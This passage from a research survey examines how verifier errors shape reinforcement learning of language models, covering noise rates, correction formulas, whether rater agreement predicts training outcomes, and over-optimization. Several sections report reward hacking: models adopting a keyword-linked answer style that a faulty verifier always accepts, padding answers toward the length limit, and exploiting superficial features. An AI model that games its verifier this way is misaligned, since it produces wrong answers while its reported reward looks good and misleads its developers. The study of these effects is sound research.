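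The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that false positives do more harm than false negatives, by about 1.4 percentage points. Rad and colleagues connect this with the speed of learning late in training, but their formulas for that stage favour the verifier without false negatives, which did worse. The early stage of training offers a better explanation. When about 13% of answers are right, the verifier that rejects 70% of right answers accepts few answers, but all of them are right. The verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers accepts about 74% of all answers, and only about 17% of those are right. Its rewards also vary more, so dividing by their spread weakens the signal further. By the $J/\sigma$ formula, the gap in scaled reward between right and wrong answers at that stage is 1.56 with the false negatives and 0.68 with the false positives.

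In other experiments, models learned from very noisy verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment by Ang Lv and colleagues in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths questions. With correct rewards, the model reached 75.85% on MATH-500, a test of competition problems. With rewards reversed on 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers to them earned more than right ones, it still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J is 0.4 at that level, which should only have slowed its learning.

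The misled novices can still do harm, even though the Qwen model learned when J was −1 on the reversed questions. It probably learned because nothing in a question's wording showed whether its reward was reversed. The same methods solve both sorts of question, so a push towards good arithmetic on 60% of them outweighs a push away from it on 40%. But a model can tell questions about feverish children from other questions, and can learn to give the popular wrong answer to those alone.

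Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show that how random errors are arranged matters even when their rate stays the same. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems and reversed 10% of the verdicts in different ways. They scored each training run at its best point by the average share of unit tests passed on 90 other problems, with a small penalty for badly formatted answers.

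| Errors at a 10% rate | Best score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 4 |
| Reverse the results of every attempt in a group together | 0.891 | 6 |
| Reverse the results of each attempt separately | 0.864 | 2 |
| Reverse each individual test result separately | 0.854 | 2 |

J is 0.8 in the three noisy settings. If all eight attempts at a problem are right and the verifier rejects them all, their scores are still equal and the update does nothing. If it instead reverses each verdict independently with 10% probability, it rejects at least one attempt in 57% of such groups, and the update penalizes a right answer. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

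Plesner and colleagues found that when whole groups of verdicts were reversed, the score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the clean result, 0.890, at error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The score fell substantially at error rates of 40% and above. The 95% interval at 20% ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the paper's title is a stronger claim than the data support. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which reversing verdicts separately lowered the score by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study penalized drift and left out clipping, a common limit on the size of each update. Restoring clipping recovered about six points.

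### The same errors in training and in selection

The harm from a given error rate also depends on what the developer uses the verifier for. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) used the same faulty verifiers to train a 1-billion-parameter model on school word problems and to choose the best of 32 answers from the untrained model.

| Verifier | Accuracy after training (two runs) | Accuracy of the chosen answer |
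|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 18.3% | 20.9% |
| Correct | 44.4% | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 42.1% and 45.9% | 53.1% |
| Checks only the format | 26.0% and 22.5% | 21.3% |

Reversing a tenth of the verdicts removed no measurable part of the gain from training, but 43% of the gain from selection. Training averages over many verdicts, so random mistakes tend to cancel. In selection, the developer has to submit one of the accepted answers. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, a developer with a perfect verifier finds a right answer among 32 attempts about 81% of the time. With 10% of verdicts reversed, about 32% of the accepted answers are right.

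Hou's further claim, that dividing by the spread of rewards exactly cancels the loss of signal, seems too strong. It would hold if noise multiplied every reward by J, but each reward stays at 0 or 1, and noise changes which attempts get the 1. Rad and colleagues' formula implies that reversing 10% of verdicts when 18% of attempts are right leaves about 72% of the normalized gap. Adam, the optimization method Hou used, adjusts the size of each update and may have made up some of the difference. Two runs of 80 steps are too few to rule out a small harmful effect from the noise.

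### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In all of these experiments except the format check, an error was equally likely whatever the answer contained. Real verifiers often make the same mistake every time an answer has some property. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such systematic errors into a verifier to see how they affected what a model learned. Two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, practised adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers. Both started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with a sound verifier.

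| Fault in the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors on 20% or 50% of right answers, or of wrong ones | Slower, usually with a similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, with a similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stalls below the clean result |
| Accepts any answer that contains a certain keyword | Stalls or collapses, depending on the keyword |

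Gupta and Joshi report that the clean run reached a final accuracy of 85.6%. With one keyword the model reached 64.3%, and with another it ended at 0.6%, far below where it had started.

The models adopted the way of answering that usually went with each keyword, rather than inserting the keyword into an otherwise unchanged answer. For the first keyword, this was ordinary working with a polite opening. For the second, it was a format in which the model made up the result instead of calculating it.

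This can happen even when J is high. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are in a style that is always wrong but that the verifier always accepts. The other 95% are right 40% of the time, and the verifier judges all of them correctly. It accepts only about 8% of wrong answers, so J is 0.92. But answers in the bad style always earn 1 while the others earn 0.4 on average, so the comparison within each group favours the bad style. As that style spreads, the false-positive rate rises. Once every answer uses it, the verifier accepts everything, and both J and the model's accuracy are 0. If the verifier instead accepted a random 8% of wrong answers, the model would have no such style to adopt, and training would continue towards right answers.

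Egashira and colleagues summarized the danger of a trigger with what they call its conditional advantage. They scored every answer with the true verifier, compared the score with those of the answer's group, and averaged the result over the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are right more often than the others. They then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers.

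| | Trigger goes with better answers | Trigger goes with worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common before training | Accuracy tends to stall | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare before training | Trigger can spread, and accuracy stalls | Trigger dies out and does little harm |

The verifier's initial error rate predicted little about the outcome of training. When the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the truth, accuracy stalled. When it accepted them on only one side, the range of accepted wrong answers was half as large and the initial false-positive rate was lower, but the result was worse, especially for the larger model. This is probably because errors on both sides pull the model in opposite directions, while errors on one side teach it to overestimate or underestimate.

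The error rate can also overstate the harm to training. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so its initial false-negative rate was close to 100% and its J was close to 0. The smaller model learned to answer in Chinese, the false-negative rate fell, and accuracy then improved. Training took longer than with a sound verifier but didn't stall. False negatives teach a model to avoid the answers that are wrongly rejected, which does little damage if the model can still give a right answer another way.

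When Egashira and colleagues used the true verifier for one step in ten, a run that would have stalled mostly recovered. A run that would have collapsed needed the true verifier on every second step. In most cases the model kept the triggering behaviour and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so the model learned only from the steps that used the true verifier.

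Researchers added these faults on purpose, in one arithmetic task with small models. The results show that an initially rare error can ruin training, but not how often the errors of real verifiers do so.

### A leaky test suite

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors already present in a test suite in ordinary use. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version adds about a hundred tests per problem. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and the analysis before the results existed. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps on 250 problems, using either the original tests or only the added tests as the reward, with five runs for each.

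The model trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward during training. On held-out problems, which Zhang scored with the larger kind of suite, it was only 0.20 points behind the other model (90% interval from 0.42 ahead to 0.74 behind). Both models improved on their starting point by 1.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the set of problems. The scoring resembled the other model's reward, so if anything it favoured that model. In experiments on two other small models, the gap also stayed within the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance.

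So the weak tests inflated the reward without much effect on ability. The false positives were persistent, since the same wrong program passes the same tests every time, but they didn't spread as Egashira and colleagues' keywords did. In the main model, the share of rewarded programs that failed the added tests was about the same at the end of training as at the beginning, and the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program.

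The likely reason is that each checker error affected only one problem. Mishandling an empty list in one exercise brings no extra reward in the next, whereas a keyword that the verifier always accepts is rewarded on every prompt. The wrong programs also varied. On the problem where wrong programs received the most reward, all 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, so the model had no single error to repeat. When right and wrong programs in the same group both passed, they received the same reward, so the update favoured neither.

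Zhang could predict on which problems training would reward incorrect programs. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each problem and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the added ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives that training later rewarded on each problem. On the 77 problems that the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the added tests, against 2.1% on the other 173. The check finds weak tests, but the experiment provides little evidence on whether it predicts damage from training on them, because that damage was close to zero.

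The added tests used to identify false positives also contain errors. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them and found that only 47.6% were wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). Most of the others failed because of faulty added tests, invalid inputs or time limits. A developer who counted every failure as a false positive would roughly double the estimated number of false positives.

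The result holds for small models and short runs. With five runs in each version, the experiment couldn't reliably detect a true gap much smaller than 1.5 points. In an exploratory analysis of the held-out problems that the check had flagged, the main model did 1.6 points worse with the weak tests, but the pattern didn't replicate cleanly in the other two models.

### Where the evidence agrees

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of errors a verifier makes matters more than the number. Random errors usually just delay learning, while errors that a model can find and repeat cause learning to stall or collapse. Systematic errors that the model can't trigger do limited or gradual harm. In one example of gradual harm, which resembles the novices' misconception, developers replaced correct answer keys with a model's own plausible mistakes. Accuracy on five maths tests fell by 1.5 points when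 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

This view explains why some studies found imperfect verifiers good enough while others found noisy data destructive. The first group mostly reversed verdicts at random, and the second used wrong keys that followed the model's own errors. But the 58 studies cover a narrow range. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks were in maths, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Other models may not behave the same way, since the Llama model collapsed at a noise level that Qwen tolerated. Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction and kind of effect because the studies differ too much to compare effect sizes.

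### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a verifier's error rates, it is possible to adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. The backward correction solves the formula for the true reward, turning a verdict $v$ into

$$\hat r = \frac{v-a}{1-a-b}.$$

With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.1$, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.143 and a rejected one gets −0.286. A right answer then averages $0.9\times1.143-0.1\times0.286=1$ and a wrong one averages $0.2\times1.143-0.8\times0.286=0$, the same as with a perfect verifier. The weakness is that dividing by $J$ magnifies every random mistake, tenfold if $J$ is 0.1.

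The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $b$. It gives accepted answers a weight of $b$ and rejected ones a weight of $b-1$ (0.1 and −0.9 in the example). Right answers then average $0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0$ and wrong ones $0.2\times0.1-0.8\times0.9=-0.7$, so training makes wrong answers less likely without, on average, rewarding or penalizing right ones. To estimate $b$ during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model and count how many it accepts.

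Both corrections have to come after the algorithm compares and rescales the rewards within each group. The backward formula only shifts and stretches the rewards, so the usual rescaling would undo it completely. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward version raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false negatives depended on the answer's format, but gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based verifier when the errors were natural.

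The corrections assume that every right answer has the same chance of rejection and every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance. For the misled novices, the backward correction would divide by the average J of 0.36, multiplying every reward difference by about 2.8. On the 30% of items with a J of −0.90, this would train the model more strongly towards the misconception. The forward correction also failed on the wrong keys that followed the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against an error that the model can learn to trigger.

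### Measuring more than a rate

Error rates give a developer a first comparison between verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500 in which a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. The difference in training is probably larger than the gap in J, because wrongly rejecting answers mostly weakens the training signal, while wrongly accepting them may reward a bad habit. The program's error rate also depends on its settings. In another audit, four configurations of widely used maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

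The developer measures a checker's error rates on a particular set of answers, but a model's answers change during training. In one study, the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting both error rates on answers from the model being trained, at the start and end of training.

Most of the indices in the earlier sections give at most an overall rate. Agreement between raters is an average over items, and it rises when the raters share a mistake. A composite index reduces verification to one grade per task. These summaries can't distinguish the careless novices from the misled ones, or a keyword that works everywhere from a weak test in one exercise. A developer who wants to do so needs the individual verdicts on a sample of answers that a better verifier has also judged. Sorting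 the disagreements by prompt shows whether J is negative on some topics. Sorting them by features of the answer, such as length, format or phrasing, shows whether the model could get more reward by changing its style. The expert–novice gap can also show where J is negative if the developer computes it item by item, and the experts in the medical example would expose the misconception. The developer has to keep sorting by answer features during training, because a style that is absent from the first sample may be common a few hundred steps later.

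## Whether the measures predict reward over-optimization and failed training

Sorting a verifier's mistakes by prompt and by answer style requires a second, better verifier and many hours. Rater agreement takes far less work to measure, and it would be enough if it predicted which training runs succeed. To test that, researchers measure agreement before training, train a model on the signal, and have a different judge assess the trained model's answers. They need many verifiers or tasks, because a single success or failure is consistent with almost any theory. They also need to repeat each run, since two runs can differ by chance, and to compare the result with an untrained model and a model trained on a meaningless reward.

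Few studies come close to testing whether these measures predict reward over-optimization or failed training. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) write that it is unclear how well a verifier's agreement with a reference predicts the results of training on rubrics. They cite two 2025 papers on why a reward model's test scores are an imperfect guide to how well models trained with it perform. All of this work concerns agreement, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test of the expert–novice gap, the cost ratio or the resolution delay.

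### Twelve verifiers on medical, legal and financial rubrics

Plesner and colleagues ran the closest thing to a full test, using about 11,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. They took questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and PRBench, which covers law and finance. Each question has a rubric of criteria, with positive weights for merits and negative weights for faults. The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the verifier marks as met, divided by the total positive weight. For example, an answer that earns a 10-point merit, misses a 5-point merit and commits a 5-point fault gets $(10-5)/15$, or 0.33.

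1. They had 52 language models mark answers from Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and chose 12 of them as verifiers.
2. They compared each verifier's marks on 20 hard questions with the marks of three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and averaged the results. For a mixed set they added 20 ordinary questions.
3. They used the verifiers' marks as rewards to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.
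4. The same three reference models then scored the trained models on other questions, 140 in medicine and 53 to 55 each in law and finance.

They summarized agreement as F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the verifier's "met" marks that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's "met" marks that the verifier also gives. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, so a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.83 give 0.76. The table shows the results on the hard medical questions, with a dash where no completed run was available.

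| Verifier | F1 | 8B model's score | 4B model's score | 1.7B model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 120B | 0.79 | 0.31 | – | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 flash preview | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
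| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Ministral 14B | 0.69 | 0.29 | – | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 4 small | 0.60 | 0.27 | – | 0.20 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No training | | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

LFM2 was the weakest verifier by agreement. The references marked about 40% of criteria as met, so marking every criterion as met would give an F1 of about 0.57, slightly above LFM2's. The two smaller models trained on LFM2's marks did worse than with no training. The smallest collapsed, and its average answer shrank from 808 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about one.

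Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B had the same F1, so agreement didn't show that Qwen's marks would be worse for training. Training on Gemma's marks produced some of the best models in the experiment, while training on Qwen's left every model below its starting point. J would not have distinguished them either, since the reported precision, recall and accuracy imply a J of roughly 0.55 for Qwen and 0.58 for Gemma.

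Plesner and colleagues don't identify the cause of the Qwen failure, but missing verdicts in their screening data are a clue. Qwen3 8B returned no verdict on 8.2% of criteria, the highest rate among the twelve verifiers, and the agreement figures cover only the criteria that a verifier marked. GPT oss 120B was the only other verifier with missing verdicts, at 2.7%, and its legal and financial models also did worse than its agreement would suggest. Two cases could easily be a coincidence, but counting missing verdicts takes little effort.

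### How well agreement ranked the other verifiers

Without the two failures, ten verifiers remain. The rank correlation between their F1 and the 8B model's score is about 0.61 on the hard medical questions, which would be useful, and about 0.15 on the mixed medical questions. With ten verifiers, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.9 on the hard questions and from about −0.5 to 0.7 on the mixed ones, so this sample is too small to show whether ranking verifiers by F1 is useful.

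In finance, six verifiers with F1 scores from 0.66 to 0.80 all produced models that scored 0.45 or 0.46 on the mixed questions, against 0.23 for the untrained model. Choosing among these six by agreement would have neither helped nor hurt.

Plesner and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the trained models' scores each summary of agreement explained. When they left out the Qwen3 8B verifier, the identity of the verifier that supplied the rewards explained an extra 25.5% of the variation. Accuracy alone explained 16.5%, F1 explained 11.9%, and how consistently a verifier repeated its own marks explained 0.2%. When they included the Qwen verifier and looked only at the 8B models, the verifier's identity explained 43.4%, but no summary of agreement explained more than 4.3%. Agreement therefore tracked the differences among the other verifiers fairly well but did not account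 for the largest failure, which occurred with the Qwen verifier.

A developer mostly wants to know which verifier to choose, so the table below compares several selection rules. For each rule, it shows the share of the available improvement that the chosen verifier delivered, averaged over every combination of subject, question set and reference model.

| Rule | Share of available improvement |
|---|---|
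| Always choose Gemma 4 26B | 95% |
| Choose the verifier whose scores correlate best with the references' | 85% |
| Choose the highest product of F1 and that correlation | 84% |
| Choose the cheapest verifier with an accuracy of at least 0.80 | 82% |
| Choose the cheapest verifier | 82% |

The first rule can't serve as advice, because the researchers picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results. Measuring agreement gave results two or three percentage points better than buying the cheapest verifier. The gain was small partly because the cheapest verifier, GPT oss 20B, happened to agree with the references fairly well. If LFM2 had been the cheapest, requiring a minimum accuracy would have helped much more.

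Prices differed far more than results did. At the recorded prices, marking 1,000 answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT oss 20B. A 100-step run produces 96,000 answers, so marking them would cost about $12,800, $43 and $8 respectively. Opus used only about four times as many tokens as Gemma, so most of the cost difference between them came from the price per token.

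### What this test leaves open

The reference models can be wrong. Any two of them agreed on between 84.4% and 90.8% of criteria, and all three agreed on 81.5%. Gemma 4 31B agreed with them about 86% of the time on the mixed questions, which is about as often as they agreed with one another. Above that level, a higher agreement score may only mean that a verifier shares the references' habits. Two human experts reviewed 50 of Opus's marks and found no errors, but the error rate could still be as high as about 6%, and people are more likely to accept a plausible mark than to give the same mark themselves.

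The samples are also small. The 20 hard questions have roughly 230 criteria, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, or more if errors cluster by question. Plesner and colleagues did not repeat the training runs with different random seeds, so a gap of 0.02 between two models may be chance. They also couldn't afford to train on a reference model's marks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a much better verifier would have produced a much better model.

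Because the same models supplied both the agreement figures and the final scores, any bias they share with a verifier would raise both, which should make agreement look more predictive than it is. One possible shared bias is toward long answers. In the legal and financial runs, scores rose as the average answer grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. By the end, between 35% and 96% of answers were cut off at the limit. The extra length may have been useful detail or over-optimization that the judges rewarded, and only a reader who doesn't share the models' biases could tell which.

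An average score can also hide a loss on some of the questions. Training with seven of the eleven verifiers left the 1.7B model below its untrained score of 0.29 on the mixed medical questions, but training with nine of them raised its score on the hard questions alone. With GPT oss 20B as verifier, the reported scores imply that the model's score rose from 0.08 to 0.21 on hard questions and fell from about 0.42 to 0.29 on ordinary ones.

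### Agreement that falls during training

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how a reward model's accuracy changes as training changes the answers it judges. They collected the answers a language model wrote throughout training. They called an answer "supported" if the reward model's training data made every token possible at its position, and "unsupported" if the data made any token impossible. For each answer, they checked whether the reward model agreed with a stronger gold model about whether the answer was better than the untrained model's.

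The reward model was right on 75.91% of supported answers, about the same as on its ordinary test set, and on 58.10% of unsupported ones. Guessing is right half the time, so the model beat guessing by about 26 points on supported answers and 8 on unsupported ones. The share of unsupported answers grew during training. If it grew from 10% to 50%, accuracy over all answers would fall from 74% to 67%, and at 90% it would be 60%. The accuracy measured before training, 76%, would not reflect this drop.

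The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which strong optimization moves a model towards answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data. Superficial features such as length or a confident tone dominate the scores of those answers.

One response is to keep training away from answers the reward model can't judge. Dai and colleagues do this by assigning the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens. Another response is to track the share of unsupported answers, which is a useful early warning because calculating it requires no new judgments.

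### How much optimization the preference data can support

Researchers study over-optimization to learn how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 curve for best-of-n sampling, $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, peaks at a true reward of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The curve describes a run well after $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted, but predicting a run requires knowing them beforehand. Gao and colleagues found that these constants vary smoothly with the size of the reward model, but much less regularly with the amount of preference data.

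Aouad and colleagues filled in the role of data with an argument about selection. Suppose the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ answers is then, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ better than a typical one. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers, and only some fraction $p$ of them are relevant to any one prompt. No training method can learn which of the remaining answers are good, so the data limit the gain. The divergence $K$ that the developer allows sets a second limit, because a model that must stay close to its starting point can concentrate on its best answers only so much. The gain in true reward therefore can't exceed

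$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

They also prove that a well-designed procedure reaches this order of gain, apart from constant factors.

The formula can be used to set the budget. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons, of which 1% are relevant to each prompt. The data term is then $\log 201$, or 5.3, so a divergence above 5.3 doesn't raise the limit any further. Choosing the best of $N$ answers gives a divergence of about $\log N-(N-1)/N$, so 5.3 corresponds to the best of about 550. Past that point the developer is mostly selecting for errors in the reward model. In practice nobody knows $p$, which Aouad and colleagues treat as a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts.

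They tested the formula with reward models that had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They raised $N$ up to 8,192 for each model and recorded the highest true reward on 128 new prompts, as measured by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward models, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The steep fall in returns from additional data is therefore more certain than the exact formula. They didn't train a language model on the rewards.

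### Where annotator disagreement enters

In this theory, disagreement between annotators affects how close a developer can get to the upper limit with a given amount of data, but not the limit itself. Aouad and colleagues tested this by replacing the gold model's noise-free verdicts with verdicts drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which produces more errors on close pairs than on lopsided ones. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. Two annotators with this error rate would agree with each other at least 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing.

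The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve still explained 95.1% of the variation for the smallest reward models. This fit indicates that the gain kept growing in the same pattern, but it doesn't measure how much of the gain the noise removed. A rough calculation suggests that the loss is modest. If a third of the labels are wrong at random, J is about 0.33, and estimating a preference equally well takes about $1/J^2$, or nine, times as many labels. The 300,000 noisy comparisons would then be worth about 33,000 clean ones. Since the gain depends on $\sqrt{\log M}$, this would reduce it by about 9%.

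By this reasoning, low agreement mainly means that a developer needs more labels, and it is a poor predictor of failure. The reasoning assumes that annotators make independent mistakes, mostly on close calls. It fails for novices who share a misconception, because more of their labels would only make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. A shared misconception also raises agreement, so high agreement can accompany a greater risk of over-optimization than low agreement caused by independent mistakes.

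### A clean signal that added little

The diagnosis problems of Sagtani and Garg would score near the maximum on an index of verifiability, yet training with program-checked rewards added almost no improvement after training on worked demonstrations.

The researchers hadn't planned to study what the rewards add once a model has seen the demonstrations. In a pilot, 15 steps of reinforcement learning moved the untrained model's average score from 31.1 to 31.4 out of 100, while one pass through 1,200 demonstrations took it to 78.5. Before the main run, they amended the plan in writing to include the question and fixed how they would describe a small effect. The main run gave these scores.

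| Training | Hard problems of familiar kinds | Unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| Rewards only, 60 steps | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| Demonstrations only | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| Demonstrations, then rewards | 83.0 | 85.8 |

The whole procedure gained 52 points between the first row and the last, but nearly all of that gain came from the demonstrations. Studies that report only the total gain can make any reward signal look valuable.

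The model trained on demonstrations still had room to improve, as it was 17.2 points short of a perfect score on the hard problems. But on 95 of the 160 hard problems that it hadn't fully solved, three separate attempts earned identical scores, so the update would have had no higher-scoring attempt to reinforce. Sagtani and Garg offer this explanation as a hypothesis and haven't tested it by building problems on which the model's errors vary.

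If they are right, the share of prompts on which repeated attempts earn different scores would predict gains better than the verifier's accuracy does. Measuring it takes a few attempts per prompt and no reference judge. The share depends on both the model and the task, so a rating of the task alone cannot capture it. However, the conditions favoured the demonstrations, which were perfect solutions from the program that generated the problems. Rewards might help more with a larger model or flawed demonstrations.

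An accurate verifier doesn't guarantee a sound task. A simple keyword search scored 100% on an early version of these problems because the prompts accidentally gave away the answers. After a fix, it scored 29.6%. The grading program was equally reliable before and after the fix, but training on the first version would have taught a model to look for leaked answers.

### Meaningless rewards that seemed to work

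Conversely, scores can rise even when the reward carries no information. Plesner and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Rulin Shao and colleagues, which reported that Qwen2.5-Math models improved at mathematics when training rewarded their answers at random. A random reward has a J of 0, so on average it shouldn't help.

Later papers attribute the gains to two causes. One is contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems in earlier training, so almost any further training could elicit the answers. The other is clipping, which limits the size of each update. Clipping can keep the random updates from cancelling exactly, so the model drifts towards answers it already preferred, and its score rises if those answers tended to be right.

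A smaller version of the effect appears outside mathematics. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) rewarded a model for writing answers to which a second model assigned high probability. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model this way with eight versions of the second model, including an untrained one with random weights. Two AI judges then compared the Qwen model's answers from before and after training on 805 prompts.

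| Second model | Trained model preferred to untrained one |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 55.8% |
| Trained models, lowest | Above 59.2% |
| Gemma 4 model, the largest tested | 70.0% |

Even odds would be 50%, so the random network produced a gain of 5.8 points, 29% of the best verifier's 20. It always gives the same text the same score, so it may consistently reward some surface feature that the judges happened to like. The trained verifiers did better, and larger ones generally did better than smaller ones, although a larger Qwen verifier did no better than smaller Qwen verifiers. This is only mild evidence that a verifier's ability predicts the result, because it comes from one small learner and AI judges.

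LFM2 agreed with the references about as well as a verifier that marks everything "met", yet the 8B model trained on its marks scored 0.21 on the hard medical questions, against 0.16 without training. A developer who saw only that rise might conclude that LFM2 was an acceptable verifier. A control run with shuffled rewards would show how much of a gain comes from the training procedure and how much from the reward signal. For a small model, it takes about as much compute as one more training run.

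### Verifier strength in agents that revise themselves

A similar prediction problem arises when a platform improves its own AI agents. Wang and Qi study a process in which software reads records of an agent's failures, proposes a change such as a new line in its instructions, and installs the change if a verifier approves. Their airline experiment tested changes to instructions without training any weights, and it was too small to rule out chance. In a second domain, retail, the slope of the loss against verifier strength was close to zero (+0.008, 95% interval −0.115 to 0.109), but the candidates were so similar that even a perfect verifier would have made little difference.

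The researchers had hoped to find a minimum strength for a verifier but did not find one. Choices began to suffer when the verifier's correlation with the reference fell below 0.41 if the platform averaged 60 runs per candidate, 0.56 with 30 runs and 0.49 with 15. So a threshold that a developer calibrates in one setup may not hold in another, even on the same tasks.

A single strength score also did not show whether a check tended to approve failures or reject successes. Measured against the reference, an AI judge scored 0.70 and a check for matching actions scored 0.67. The judge wrongly approved 10% of failures and wrongly rejected 21% of successes, while the action check wrongly approved 21% of failures and wrongly rejected 12% of successes. Only wrong approvals let a harmful change through. With so few tasks, though, this difference could also be due to chance.

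All four of the judge's wrong approvals came from a single task, which it had judged four times. Treating the runs as independent would give an upper bound of about 20% on its false-positive rate, while counting by task gives about 37%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, a developer would need the judge to make no wrong approvals on 59 different failed tasks.

Given these uncertainties, Wang and Qi would let a change go live without human approval only if the platform has measured the verifier's strength and kept the old version of the agent. In their tests, restoring a saved prompt returned the agent's behaviour to normal, but having an optimizer write a new prompt to undo the change did not. Restoring the old prompt doesn't undo the effects the changes had while they were live, when they altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation.

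They also recommend a test that can catch a useless verifier in about 40 calls. The developer removes all trace of the property the verifier is supposed to judge and checks whether the score changes. This test would have immediately caught the judge that always returned 0.250.

### Probing a verifier with the best of n answers

A developer can push against a verifier without training anything, by choosing the best of several answers.

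1. The model writes, say, 64 answers to each of 100 prompts.
2. The verifier scores all of them.
3. For each prompt, the developer takes the verifier's favourite among the first answer alone, the first 4, the first 16 and all 64.
4. A trusted judge, who doesn't see the verifier's scores, rates these favourites.
5. The developer plots the judge's average rating against $n$.

The judge would rate at most 400 medical answers, which would cost up to $4,000 at $10 each. Scoring the 6,400 answers with a verifier like Gemma 4 26B would cost about $3. If ratings run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a drop of less than about 0.08 between two points on the curve could be chance, so a developer who wants to detect smaller drops needs more prompts.

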